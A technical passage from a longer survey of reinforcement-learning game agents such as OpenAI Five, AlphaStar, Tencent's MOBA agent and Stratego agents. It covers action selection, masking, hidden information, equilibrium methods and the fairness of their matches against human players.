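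Selecting units is the hardest part, because a player can give one order to any group. An army of 50 units contains 2^50, or about 10^15, possible groups. AlphaStar selects units with a pointer network, which scores every unit on the agent's list and picks one. It then scores the units again, taking earlier picks into account, and repeats this until it picks the option to stop. Picking 12 units out of 50 takes 13 rounds, each with at most 51 scores. Because the outputs point to items on a list, the same network works for an army of any size.

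### Choosing a target by attention

*Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes three groups of outputs, or heads, in Tencent's forty-hero agent. The first sets what to do, such as moving, attacking or using a skill, the second sets whom to target, and the third sets how to act, through horizontal and vertical offsets for movement and skills.

The "whom" head uses target attention, which Ye and colleagues developed for the one-against-one agent. The network turns the output of its LSTM into a list of numbers called a query, q. It also describes each unit on the map with a list of the same length, called a key, k. The probability of targeting unit i is

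p(i) = exp(q · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ)

Here q · k means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Suppose the query is (2, 1), and the keys are (1, 1) for an enemy hero, (1, 0) for a turret and (0, 1) for a creep. The scores are 3, 2 and 1, which give probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The score depends on a unit's condition rather than its place on a list, so what the agent learns about one weakened enemy can carry over to another. In Tencent's tests on a single hero, described in the previous section, this mechanism made the agent much stronger.

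### What is lost when the parts are independent

Tencent calls its heads hierarchical but trains them as if they were independent. Ye and colleagues found the links between the parts of an action, such as a skill and its direction, very hard to model explicitly. They also argue that treating the parts as independent leads the agent to try a wider variety of actions.

A policy that chooses the parts of a command independently can make mistakes when two different commands are equally good. Suppose a hero's two best commands are to throw a spear to the left and to cast a net to the right. An autoregressive policy can choose each half the time. If a policy with independent parts gives each skill and each direction a probability of 50 per cent, it will throw the spear to the right a quarter of the time and cast the net to the left another quarter, so half its commands will be mistakes.

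An agent that chooses each part of a command independently can still select any single command with certainty, so it loses little when one move is clearly best. Independence is a greater limitation when the agent is exploring or needs to be unpredictable, as equilibrium play in games with hidden information often requires. Tencent's agents beat professionals despite this limitation, and masks, described below, rule out some of the bad combinations.

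*Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces* (Flavin and Sen, 2026) compared independent, autoregressive and other designs across 220 configurations, on small tasks such as landing a spacecraft and pushing boulders. Autoregressive designs performed best overall but needed more computation. Separate heads on a shared network, the arrangement closest to Tencent's, offered one of the best compromises between performance and computation.

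Flavin and Sen also improved how PPO assigns credit among the parts. Ordinary PPO gives every part of an action the same advantage, so a hero who walks the right way but aims badly learns to avoid both choices. Their method estimates how much each part matters at that moment, Iₕ, as the gap between its best and worst options. It then gives part h a share of the credit:

wₕ = Iₕ / Σₖ Iₖ

If the gap is 0.9 for aiming and 0.1 for walking, aiming receives 90 per cent of the credit or blame. This method and a related variant outperformed every other version of PPO in the study. However, the discrete versions of the tasks had at most 6,561 action combinations, so the results may not carry over to a game like Dota 2.

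Autoregressive choice also has limits. *SAINT* (2025) tested policies in a navigation task while increasing the number of action parts that depended on one another. As the number grew, both independent and autoregressive policies got worse or stopped improving. A policy that used attention to relate the parts scored highest however many parts there were. In another experiment, with nearly 17 million possible actions, *SAINT* left out the method with one output per action because it would have needed too much computation.

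### Removing actions that cannot work

At any moment, many options are impossible or pointless, such as using a skill that is still recharging. An action mask removes them before the agent chooses. *Generalising Discrete Action Spaces with Conditional Action Trees* (2021) describes the usual technique, which replaces the network's score for each invalid option with a large negative number. If moving and attacking each score 1 and a skill scores 2, the agent has a 58 per cent chance of choosing the skill and a 21 per cent chance of choosing each of the others. If the skill is recharging, the mask cuts its probability to practically zero, and moving and attacking rise to 50 per cent each.

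Masking does not distort learning, because the resulting updates still follow a valid policy gradient, as Huang and Ontañón (2020) showed in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*. In effect, the agent learns a policy that never chooses the masked actions.

Tencent's mask blocks movement into obstacles, skills that are recharging, actions that an enemy's spell prevents, and choices ruled out for particular heroes or items. OpenAI's filters checked, among other things, whether a primary action had a valid target nearby. They did not remove every bad choice of unit, and a command with an invalid target did nothing.

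An agent could in principle learn all this by trial and error. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, explain why that is slow. Suppose an agent must cross a long corridor and then descend a staircase. In the corridor, "descend" never works, so training lowers its probability there. The same network parameters also control behaviour at the staircase, so the probability falls there too, before the agent has ever reached it. For a simplified network with n actions, they prove that after T updates the probability at the staircase is at most

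e^(−K) / n

K is the total suppression over those updates, and it grows as long as the agent practises only in the corridor. Rewarding the policy for randomness, as OpenAI did with its entropy term, limits the fall but does not prevent it.

Zabounidis and colleagues observed the effect in Craftax, a single-player game with 43 actions. Without a mask, the probability of descending at a staircase fell from about 2 per cent to below 0.01 per cent within 50 million frames. The agents eventually recovered, and masking improved the final results only modestly, with the largest network averaging a score of 45.6 with masks and 43.9 without. In a simpler version of the game, masks made no clear difference. This fits Tencent's finding that a mask shortened training by 15 hours but did not make the agent stronger.

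The benefit also depends on how much the mask covers. *Gym-μRTS* (2021), which provides a small real-time strategy game for research, supplies masks for both the type of action and its details. A widely used StarCraft II interface masks only the type, which could explain why another study found that masks made less difference in StarCraft II.

A masked agent may never learn which actions are possible. When Zabounidis and colleagues removed the masks after training, a Craftax agent's score fell from 45.6 to −0.9. When they also trained the network to predict valid actions and used its predictions as the mask, the score recovered to 43.2. In Dota 2 and Honor of Kings the software can always supply a mask, so this weakness does not show in matches. Some of the agents' apparent knowledge of the rules is therefore in the surrounding program rather than in the network.

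### Why large action spaces make old data harder to use

Splitting actions into parts also affects how an agent learns from off-policy data, because the probability ratio ρ for a complete action is the product of the ratios for its parts. Suppose AlphaStar selected 12 units in 13 rounds, and the updated policy is 5 per cent less likely to make each choice. The ratio for the whole selection is then 0.95^13, or about 0.51. A correction such as V-trace therefore roughly halves the action's weight even though the policy has barely changed, and these reductions multiply from step to step.

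DeepMind's practice of updating each action in three separate pieces reduced this loss, even though AlphaStar chose the parts in sequence. Tencent went further and calculated a separate ratio for every part:

Σᵢ E[ ρᵢA ]

When each part of an action has its own probability ratio, PPO's limit applies to each part rather than to the whole action. If five parts each become 15 per cent more likely, every ratio is 1.15, which is inside the limit of 1.2, but the complete action becomes about twice as likely (1.15^5 ≈ 2.01). Separate ratios therefore keep more of the learning signal, but they let the policy change faster than a limit on the whole action would allow.

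### What the agents did not decide

Hand-written rules made several of OpenAI Five's decisions:

- **Abilities.** Heroes improved their abilities in a fixed order as they gained levels.
- **Purchases.** Heroes bought lasting items in a fixed order and replaced supplies, such as healing items, as they used them up.
- **Inventory.** A rule kept roughly the most valuable items ready for use and put the rest in the hero's backpack.
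- **The courier.** A simple program controlled the unit that carries items from the shop to the heroes.

During training, OpenAI varied the order of abilities and purchases at random so that the agent could cope with opponents who chose differently. It also removed four items and power-ups that let a player control several units at once, so the agent avoided AlphaStar's problem of selecting which units to command.

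Berner and colleagues believed that the agent could have played better without the scripts, but they saw no need to remove them once it was superhuman. Handing a decision over to the agent was also risky, because it sometimes quickly learned never to use a new action and so never found the few situations in which that action helped.

The scripted decisions matter strategically. Wei and colleagues explain that an Honor of Kings player facing a mage might buy items that resist magic. A fixed buying order cannot adapt to the opponent. In their experiments, Wei and colleagues kept purchases and skill upgrades the same for both sides. The published list of actions for Tencent's forty-hero agent includes neither, which suggests that its policy did not control them.

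AlphaStar's network chose what to build, research and attack, with no scripted decisions of this kind. Human games still shaped those choices, because training used the statistic z to reward the main agents for following human build orders.

### What the size of an action space measures

The number of possible actions is a poor guide to how much an agent learned. OpenAI Five never learned to use its delay setting, and acting on the first available frame worked better. Yet that setting multiplies the number of combinations by four, from 459,270 to 1.8 million. A finer map grid also inflates the count. AlphaStar's grid has about 800 times as many points as OpenAI Five's, but two neighbouring points usually lead to nearly the same result.

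Totals for a whole match can mislead even more. Ye and colleagues compare 10^18,000 possible action sequences in one-against-one Honor of Kings with 10^360 in Go. Their calculation assumes about 100 options per decision in Honor of Kings and 250 in Go. The gap comes from the number of decisions per match, which is 9,000 in Honor of Kings and 150 in Go.

These counts also understate the importance of scripted choices. Players buy items far less often than they move or attack, and choose from a much shorter list, but a purchase can affect the rest of the match. OpenAI Five learned to coordinate movement, targets and abilities among thousands of options several times a second, while its heroes' purchases followed a fixed list.

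## How do the agents act on what they cannot see?

An agent can only target what it can see, but an unseen enemy may decide the match. All three groups used an LSTM to retain earlier observations. They differed in what else they gave the agent during play and in whether training used hidden information.

### What the agents receive instead

Berner and colleagues explain that when an enemy hero enters the fog, OpenAI Five keeps receiving the hero's last visible state at every step, including its position and health. Other inputs show whether the hero is in sight and how long ago the team last saw it. A sighting from two seconds ago narrows down the hero's position, but after a minute the hero could be in most parts of the map. OpenAI Five stops receiving observations of other enemy units when they enter the fog.

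Hand-written code also worked out some facts for the network. For example, Roshan, a powerful monster that either team can kill for a reward, returns after a delay that players cannot predict exactly. The code gave the network the earliest and latest times Roshan could return, and whether it was definitely alive or definitely dead.

AlphaStar's observations contain less information about the past. According to Vinyals and colleagues, enemy units disappear from its list of units and buildings when they enter the fog, while enemy buildings can stay on the list as snapshots. A map layer shows which areas the agent can currently see. If AlphaStar scouts an army and then loses sight of it, only the LSTM can keep a record of that army.

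Training an LSTM to remember something for minutes is difficult. OpenAI and Tencent trained theirs on stretches of 16 decisions, or about two seconds of play. The LSTM can remember things for longer, because it passes its memory from one stretch to the next. But no single update connects what the network stored a minute ago with how that information helps now. OpenAI's last-seen states and timers avoid this problem by giving the network the information at every step.

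| | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar | Tencent's forty-hero agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | LSTM with 4,096 units for each hero | Deep LSTM | LSTM with 1,024 units |
| Value function's inputs in training | Same observations as the policy | Both players' observations | Full state of the game |
| Search through future moves | Only in the draft | None | Only in the draft |

### Memory and beliefs

A more formal way to handle hidden information is to calculate a belief, which is a probability for every situation that could lie behind the fog. If s is everything the agent has observed and x is a possible situation, Bayes' rule gives

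b(x) = P(s | x) P(x) / Σ P(s | x′) P(x′)

Failing to see an enemy hero is evidence about what it is doing. Suppose a missing hero is equally likely to be preparing an ambush or collecting gold in the jungle, and the team's lookouts would spot it 80 per cent of the time in the jungle but never in an ambush. If they see nothing, the probability of an ambush rises from 50 per cent to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5), or 83 per cent.

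None of the three systems makes this calculation during a match. There are far too many possible situations to list, and the starting probabilities depend on the opponent's habits. An LSTM can still learn to store information that serves the same purpose, because training favours any memory that improves play.

OpenAI looked for some of this information by training small extra networks to predict, from the LSTM's contents, the chance of winning and which enemy buildings each hero would soon help to destroy. In a match against the world champions, the building predictions often matched what the heroes then did. The LSTM therefore held information about the agent's likely future actions. None of the predictions concerned the positions of hidden enemies, so the experiment does not show how closely the memory resembles a belief.

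### A value function that sees through the fog

AlphaStar and Tencent's forty-hero agent trained with a privileged value function, which receives information that the policy does not. The extra information makes it easier to tell whether a good result came from the agent's moves or from luck.

Suppose an enemy hero is out of sight. Half the time it is waiting in ambush, and the agent has a 20 per cent chance of winning. The other half it is far away, and the chance is 80 per cent. A value function that cannot see the enemy can only estimate 50 per cent. The agent now makes a good move that adds 5 percentage points in either case:

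| Enemy's position | Chance of winning after the move | Advantage, ordinary value function | Advantage, privileged value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| In ambush | 25% | −25 points | +5 points |
| Far away | 85% | +35 points | +5 points |
| Average | 55% | +5 points | +5 points |

Both value functions give the right answer on average, but the ordinary one is so noisy that its average over 36 such decisions still has a typical random error of 5 points, as large as the effect of the move itself.

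The extra information does not bias the policy's updates. For any number c that may depend on the hidden situation but not on the chosen action, the average contribution to the policy gradient is

Σ π(a | s) · c · ∇ log π(a | s) = c · ∇ Σ π(a | s) = 0

The last step holds because the action probabilities always add up to 1. Subtracting c therefore doesn't change the average direction of learning, but it does reduce the noise.

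The policy's inputs never include what the fog hides, so it gains no forbidden information in a match. It learns how well an action works on average across the situations that fit its observations. It cannot react to a particular ambush unless it has seen some sign of it. The value function plays no part in matches, and AlphaStar needs only 55 million of its 139 million parameters to play.

*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) helps explain the benefit of giving the value function the true state. An agent's memory can be identical after two histories that imply different beliefs about that state. An ordinary value function must give both cases the same estimate, which adds an error to the paper's proven limit on how far learning can fall short. A value function that also receives the true state avoids this error. The best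 possible policy stays the same, so the gain is in the speed of learning. The proof covers linear functions and a single agent in a fixed environment, not deep networks trained against changing opponents.

The value function still needs the agent's history as an input, because the same true state can have different values depending on what the agent remembers. For example, an agent will retreat from an ambush it has noticed but walk into one it has not. Lambrechts and colleagues cite an earlier proof that ignoring this history can bias the updates. The value function does not need the full state, however. In *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025), Ebi, Ernst and colleagues prove that any extra signal that depends on the true state can leave the updates unbiased. In their experiments, well-chosen signals matched or beat access to the full state.

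In DeepMind's test, agents whose value function received the opponent's observations won 82 per cent of their games, compared with 22 per cent for agents without this information. This was the same short test against fixed exploiters that DeepMind used for its update rules. Longer training might have narrowed the gap, because in theory the main benefit of the method is faster learning.

Tencent's agent also played better with a privileged value function, but OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions without one, so the method is not essential at that level. Berner and colleagues called the method a promising direction for future work.

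### Why a hidden choice can require randomness

Better memory cannot remove all uncertainty, because an opponent may deliberately hide a choice. Suppose a StarCraft II player must either attack early or expand the economy, without knowing whether the opponent has prepared a defence. The player's chances of winning are:

| | Opponent prepared | Opponent unprepared |
|---|---|---|
| Attack early | 30% | 80% |
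| Expand | 60% | 50% |

An opponent who knows that the player always attacks will always prepare, leaving the player with 30 per cent. An opponent who knows that the player always expands will never prepare, leaving 50 per cent. Now suppose the player attacks with probability p. The chance of winning is

- 0.3p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 − 0.3p against a prepared opponent
- 0.5(1 − p) + 0.8p = 0.5 + 0.3p against an unprepared one

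The two are equal, at 55 per cent, when p is one in six. A player who attacks at random one time in six therefore gets 55 per cent whatever the opponent does. The occasional attack makes it risky for the opponent to skip the defence. In equilibrium, the opponent prepares half the time, which holds the player to 55 per cent.

If the player in this example could scout first, they would not need to randomise. They would expand against a prepared opponent and attack an unprepared one. The opponent would then do best to prepare, and the player would win 60 per cent of the time, 5 percentage points more than without scouting.

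Ordinary reinforcement learning favours whichever action wins more often against the current opponents, rather than aiming for the one-in-six mixture. Suppose those opponents prepare 40 per cent of the time. Attacking wins 60 per cent of games and expanding wins 54 per cent, so training makes attacks more common. Once the opponents adapt by preparing more often, expanding becomes the better choice and training shifts back towards it, so the cycle repeats. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar draw their actions at random from the policy's probabilities, but nothing guarantees that those probabilities match an equilibrium. AlphaStar's league reduced cycling by keeping old strategies among the training opponents.

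### Equilibrium methods in poker

Other researchers have designed algorithms specifically to find equilibria. The standard one for games small enough to store in a table is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which underlies many strong poker programs. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) explain its main idea in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*.

Regret measures how much better a player would have done with a different choice. Suppose the player in the example expands against an unprepared opponent. Expanding wins 50 per cent of the time and attacking would have won 80, so the regret for not attacking is 30 points. The player attacks in the next round, but the opponent has prepared. Attacking wins 30 per cent of the time and expanding would have won 60, so the regret for not expanding is also 30 points. A common rule chooses actions in proportion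 to their total regret, so the player would now attack half the time and expand half the time. If both players keep using this rule, their average strategies approach the equilibrium, in which the player attacks one time in six.

CFR applies this idea separately to every set of observations a player could have when choosing. It weights each regret by how likely chance and the opponent's choices were to lead to those observations. In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average strategies provably converge to a Nash equilibrium.

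The strongest poker programs combine equilibrium methods with search, but they need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows. Texas hold'em has only 1,326 possible private hands (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*). In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank stays secret until it fights, and there are more than 10^33 possible arrangements of one player's pieces.

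### DeepNash

DeepMind's Stratego agent, DeepNash, uses neither search nor an explicit belief, so in these respects it resembles the three video-game agents. It differs in how it learns. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, changed the reward to discourage the cycles that self-play can produce. The player's reward for an action becomes

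r − η log( π(a) / π_ref(a) )

plus a matching term for the opponent. Here π_ref is a fixed reference policy and η sets the strength of the pull towards it. Suppose the reference attacks half the time, the current policy attacks 90 per cent of the time, and η is 0.2. Attacking now costs an extra 0.12 points, while expanding earns a bonus of 0.32. The further the policy drifts, the harder the reward pulls it back.

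This pull makes an idealised version of learning settle at a single point instead of circling. That point becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. In theory, the sequence converges to a Nash equilibrium of the original game. DeepNash could only approximate these steps with a neural network, and computing its exploitability was infeasible.

DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches against strong players on the Gravon games site and placed third in its rankings. Perolat and colleagues wrote that the usual ways of stabilising self-play in games such as Dota 2 and StarCraft II, including training against past versions, shaped rewards and expert data, "lack theoretical foundations, remain hard to tune and do not easily generalize". DeepNash shows that a more principled method can work in a very large game, but nobody tested whether the same method would have done better in Dota 2 or StarCraft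 II.

### Ataraxos adds beliefs and search

In late 2025, Sokota and colleagues reported a Stratego agent, Ataraxos, that does estimate its opponent's hidden pieces. They first trained a policy and value function through self-play, then trained a separate belief network on games played by the finished policy. The belief network predicts the hidden pieces one at a time, basing each prediction on the earlier ones. It can therefore generate complete, plausible arrangements without listing all 10^33 possible ones.

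Ataraxos chooses each move in four steps:

1. The belief network generates possible arrangements of the opponent's pieces.
2. For each candidate move, the program plays the game forward from these arrangements, with the policy moving for both sides.
3. The value function estimates the positions reached, and the program averages the estimates for each candidate.
4. The program adjusts the policy's probabilities for the current position, then draws a move at random from the result.

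The adjustment uses an algorithm called magnetic mirror descent, which picks the policy π that maximises

E[q(a)] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_old)

Here q(a) is the estimated value of a move. The second term keeps the policy near a reference ρ, and the third limits the change from π_old. Suppose two moves each have a probability of 50 per cent in both π_old and ρ, and their estimated values are 0.6 and 0.4. With α = 0.1 and η = 10, the new probabilities are 73 and 27 per cent. A conventional search would always choose the first move, which an opponent could learn to expect.

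Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that the agent would not adapt to him. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees. Its reinforcement learning cost about a five-hundredth as much as DeepNash's and used a thirtieth as many games. Deeper searches with more simulated games made it stronger, but better training also contributed to its advantage over earlier agents.

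A search like this would be much harder to run in Dota 2. Ataraxos looked 40 moves ahead in 1,000 simulated games and took about 1.3 seconds per move on a single GPU, using a simulator built for speed. Forty decisions in Dota 2 cover about five seconds, so 1,000 simulations would require about an hour and a half of simulated play for each decision, and OpenAI Five had to make a decision every 0.133 seconds. A shorter search, or one that considered only major decisions, might be practical, but we can't tell from Ataraxos's success in a turn-based game.

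### Does ordinary policy-gradient learning work after all?

Ataraxos also supports a simpler approach, because it trains by self-play with standard policy-gradient tools. Like magnetic mirror descent, PPO keeps some randomness in the policy and limits the size of each update. Rudolph and colleagues therefore asked whether poor tuning explained PPO's weak results in earlier research on hidden-information games.

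They wrote programs that calculate exact exploitability in five games: a version of liar's dice, and four versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. Each game has millions of distinct sets of observations, but calculating exploitability takes only 30 to 90 seconds. They compared seven algorithms, trying 50 settings for each algorithm in each game, then ran the five best settings again with ten new random seeds. The study comprised 7,000 training runs.

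None of the algorithms based on fictitious play, CFR or a related method called double oracle outperformed PPO or two similar policy-gradient methods. The algorithm behind DeepNash sometimes came close but usually did worse. These results weaken the argument that games with hidden information always need specialised algorithms, and make OpenAI's and Tencent's success with PPO less surprising.

The result is limited because four of the five games are similar, the study included only one version of each specialised approach, and every run stopped after 10 million steps. Rudolph and colleagues do not claim to have proved their hypothesis. They suggest that earlier researchers may have missed good settings because these games need stronger rewards for randomness than single-player tasks usually do. Sokota and colleagues similarly found that reducing the reward for randomness too quickly often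 left their agent easy to exploit. OpenAI cut this reward tenfold during training, but nobody measured how that affected OpenAI Five's exploitability.

*A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first proof that a policy-gradient method converges in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. The proof guarantees that at least one version of the policy produced during training, though not necessarily the last, comes close to an equilibrium of a slightly modified game. It does not cover PPO as OpenAI and Tencent used it.

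The full games of Dota 2, StarCraft II and Honor of Kings are still far too large for anyone to calculate exploitability exactly. The three agents play strongly without explicit beliefs about what they cannot see, but it is not known how close their play is to an equilibrium.

### Why teams are harder

The guarantees for two-player zero-sum games apply most directly to StarCraft II. In Dota 2 and Honor of Kings, each of the two opposing teams has five separate decision-makers. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) explains that if teammates could communicate everything, each team would in effect be a single player. Without full communication, two new problems arise.

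A Nash equilibrium can be bad for the team. Suppose two heroes can win a fight by attacking together, but either one will die if it attacks alone. If both hold back, neither gains by changing strategy alone, so holding back can be an equilibrium even though attacking together would be better for both. The team therefore needs to find the best equilibrium, not just any equilibrium.

The second problem is coordinating random choices. A team may want to choose unpredictably between attacking the left and right sides of the map, but keep all five heroes together. If each hero chooses independently with equal probability, all five go the same way only one time in sixteen. A shared coin toss would solve this. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (2016) analyses teammates who can agree on strategies in advance but must make random choices separately, which can leave them worse off than a team with a shared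 signal.

Even with a shared signal, finding the best strategy is difficult when teammates have different information. *Team Belief DAG* (2022) notes that the problem is NP-hard even for a team of two, so no known method solves every case efficiently, but efficient algorithms exist when teammates' information differs only a little.

OpenAI Five is fairly close to that easier case. A Dota 2 team shares its vision, so the five copies of the network receive nearly the same observations. OpenAI also combined part of the processed information across the copies before passing it to their separate LSTMs. Heroes can see what their teammates are doing and follow them, so they don't have to guess which side of the map to choose. But the team is not quite a single player, because each copy has its own memory and makes its own random choices.

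Agents can do well in team games without such guarantees. Sokota and colleagues applied the methods behind Ataraxos to dou dizhu, a Chinese card game in which two players with separate hidden hands cooperate against a third. Their agent beat the two leading programs, PerfectDou and DouZero, but those matches did not establish how it would fare against the best possible opponent.

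## Were the matches against people fair, and what did they measure?

Matches against people are the main evidence of how well the three agents play. Each company chose its own opponents, rules and limits on the agent, so the results are hard to compare.

### Results in Dota 2

OpenAI Five lost to professional teams before it began to beat them. The table shows its results from August 2018 onwards, as Berner and colleagues list them.

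| Date | Opponent | Won–lost | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Five strong players, four with professional experience | 2–1 | Extra couriers; the audience picked the agent's heroes in the game it lost |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 | Extra couriers |
| 22 August 2018 | paiN Gaming | 0–1 | Lineup set in advance |
| 23 August 2018 | A team of Chinese stars | 0–1 | Lineup set in advance |
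| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 | Two games with lineups set in advance |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 | Two games with the same heroes on both sides |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 | Drafted |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2–0 | Drafted |

Both teams had to choose from OpenAI's pool of heroes, which eventually had 17 of the game's 117. OpenAI also barred the items and power-up that let a player control several units (Helm of the Dominator, Manta Style, Necronomicon and the Illusion Rune). These shared rules affected the teams differently because OpenAI Five had trained under them for months, while OG's players had built their skill in the full game, where a team can counter a difficult hero with any of about a hundred others.

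The earliest matches were further from normal Dota 2. For the match on 5 August, OpenAI gave each team five couriers that could not be killed, instead of the usual one that the enemy can kill. It dropped this rule for the two games at The International later that month. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) reports that the agent had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. A third party had chosen the lineups, so the agent could not gain an advantage in the draft.

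OG had won the world championship in August 2018 but was no longer the top-rated team when it played OpenAI Five. One ranking placed it 11th in the world, according to a blog post on the match by Irpan (2019). He doubted that this mattered much, because OpenAI Five had already beaten other professional teams and because further training is usually enough to bring a semi-professional-level agent up to the level of the best players.

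### Results in Honor of Kings

Tencent's forty-hero agent played current professional teams every week from 13 February to 30 April 2020 and won 40 of 42 matches. According to *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tencent encouraged the professionals to use their best heroes and try different strategies. They had to draft from the agent's forty heroes but could buy any item. An earlier version with twenty heroes had won all 30 of its matches against professional teams.

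Tencent then put the agent into the public game from 1 to 5 May 2020. Only players at about the highest rank could enter, and anyone who beat the agent received an honorary title and in-game rewards. The agent won 627,280 of 642,047 matches, or 97.7 per cent.

### AlphaStar's two sets of results

DeepMind tested the final version of AlphaStar on Battle.net, the online system people normally use to play StarCraft II. The agent played 30 games with each race under anonymous accounts, against people who had agreed that they might face it. Its matchmaking ratings were 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. Vinyals and colleagues report that these ratings placed it above 99.8 per cent of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. The games allowed all units and used the full rules, but the agent played on only four of the seven maps then in use.

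AlphaStar's better-known victories came from an earlier version, which beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each in December 2018. That version could see the whole map without moving a camera and had looser limits on how often it could act. It played only Protoss against Protoss on one map, although TLO normally played Zerg. Both players also faced a different agent in every game, so neither could use what he had learned about one agent's habits in the next.

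Tencent's paper confuses the two versions of AlphaStar. It gives "AlphaStar Final" a record of ten wins and one loss against professionals, but the preliminary version won all ten games, and the loss came later, when MaNa beat a prototype that used a camera. The paper also gives OpenAI Five's record against professionals as 8–0, but the matches against professional teams that Berner and colleagues list add up to 13 wins and 4 losses.

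### What the agents saw and how fast they reacted

The game software sent all the agents data about units and the map, and they returned commands, so none of them looked at a screen or used a mouse.

| | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar on Battle.net | Tencent's forty-hero agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before reacting | 167 to 267 ms, averaging 217 | About 110 ms, plus a wait that the agent chose itself, averaging 370 | 193 ms |
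| Limit on actions | One decision every 133 ms for each hero | 22 actions in any five seconds | One decision every 133 ms for each hero |
| Camera | None | Had to move a camera to see full details | None described |

OpenAI gave the agent game data instead of screen images, partly to study strategy rather than vision and partly because drawing every frame would have multiplied the computation needed for training. The agent received only information that a person could also obtain, but it received all of it at every step, while a person has to click on a hero to check its items or status effects. Berner and colleagues did not think this biased the comparison much. Having all the information at once probably helped the agent most in large fights, when a player has no time to inspect ten heroes.

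OpenAI Five observed the game every four frames, and the game continued while the network chose an action, so the agent responded five to eight frames after an unexpected event. In laboratory tests, people take about 250 ms to react to something they see, and they probably take longer during a match. An earlier version of the agent reacted in 80 ms. OpenAI raised this to 200 ms before the August 2018 matches and saw no change in how the agent played, which suggests that very fast reactions were not the agent's main advantage.

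AlphaStar decided in advance when it would next look at the game, so its reaction time is not simply the sum of its two delays. If something unexpected happened halfway through a 370 ms wait, the agent would notice it 185 ms later and take another 110 ms to respond, about 295 ms in total. The true average must be higher, because the waits varied in length, sometimes lasting seconds, and an unexpected event is more likely to fall in a long wait than a short one. AlphaStar was therefore usually slower to react than the other two agents.

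Tencent also compared how often its agent and top players acted. The agent averaged 80.5 actions per minute (APM) and the players 80.3. The agent reached 300 APM or more 5 per cent of the time, and the players 4 per cent. These counts don't measure precision, which may differ because the agent never has to place a thumb on a touchscreen.

### The dispute over AlphaStar's speed

The argument about fairness was fiercest in StarCraft II, where a player who can control many units separately may defeat a larger army. When DeepMind announced AlphaStar's wins over TLO and MaNa in January 2019, it reported that AlphaStar had averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. A new version that had to use the in-game camera was almost as strong in internal tests. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking or its view of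 the whole map.

Many people who watched the games disagreed. Boing Boing quoted an essay by Aleksi Pietikäinen, who argued that AlphaStar had won through speed and precision that no person could match. He suspected that it had learned "spam clicking", the human habit of repeating unnecessary commands, from its training games, and that DeepMind had loosened the limits to allow for this. On 29 January, five days after the announcement, DeepMind clarified that TLO's use of rapid-fire keys had inflated his actions-per-minute figure, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

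Averages can hide such bursts. A player who acts at 100 APM for 55 seconds and 1,000 APM during a five-second fight averages only 175 for the minute. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, therefore measured five-second peaks in the games against MaNa and in 15 recordings of professional matches. Professionals often reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat, where many of their actions were repeated key presses. In combat they usually peaked at 200 to 350, and Korzekwa found no clear case above 450 after discounting unnecessary or non-combat commands.

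AlphaStar played fastest during combat. In every game it won against MaNa, its speed peaked at nearly 500 actions per minute or more over five seconds, and six times it stayed above 500 for longer than that. It did this without spam clicking or missing a target. Korzekwa concluded that the speed advantage was large enough to have substantially affected the match. His evidence is much more relevant than the averages in DeepMind's announcement, but it is not conclusive, because he judged by eye which moments counted as combat and was not an expert player.

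Before the Battle.net games, DeepMind added the camera, trained agents for all three races and capped them at 22 actions in five seconds. One of these actions can count as up to three in the game's APM figure, while moving the camera uses up an action but doesn't count towards APM. TLO helped set the limits and judged the result fair, though he was a co-author of the paper. In the recordings of suspected AlphaStar games that Korzekwa saw, APM peaked at only about 380, and the peaks did not occur in combat.

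The published figures from Battle.net also show the agent acting less often than its human opponents:

| Race | AlphaStar, average APM | People, average APM | AlphaStar, highest | People, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 200 | 260 | 755 | 890 |
| Protoss | 205 | 234 | 621 | 1,814 |
| Zerg | 259 | 317 | 1,192 | 4,199 |

The peak action rates recorded for human players make AlphaStar look slower by comparison than it was. No one can give 4,199 separate, well-aimed commands in a minute, but a Zerg player can hold down one key to produce a whole group of units, and the game counts every repeat as an action.

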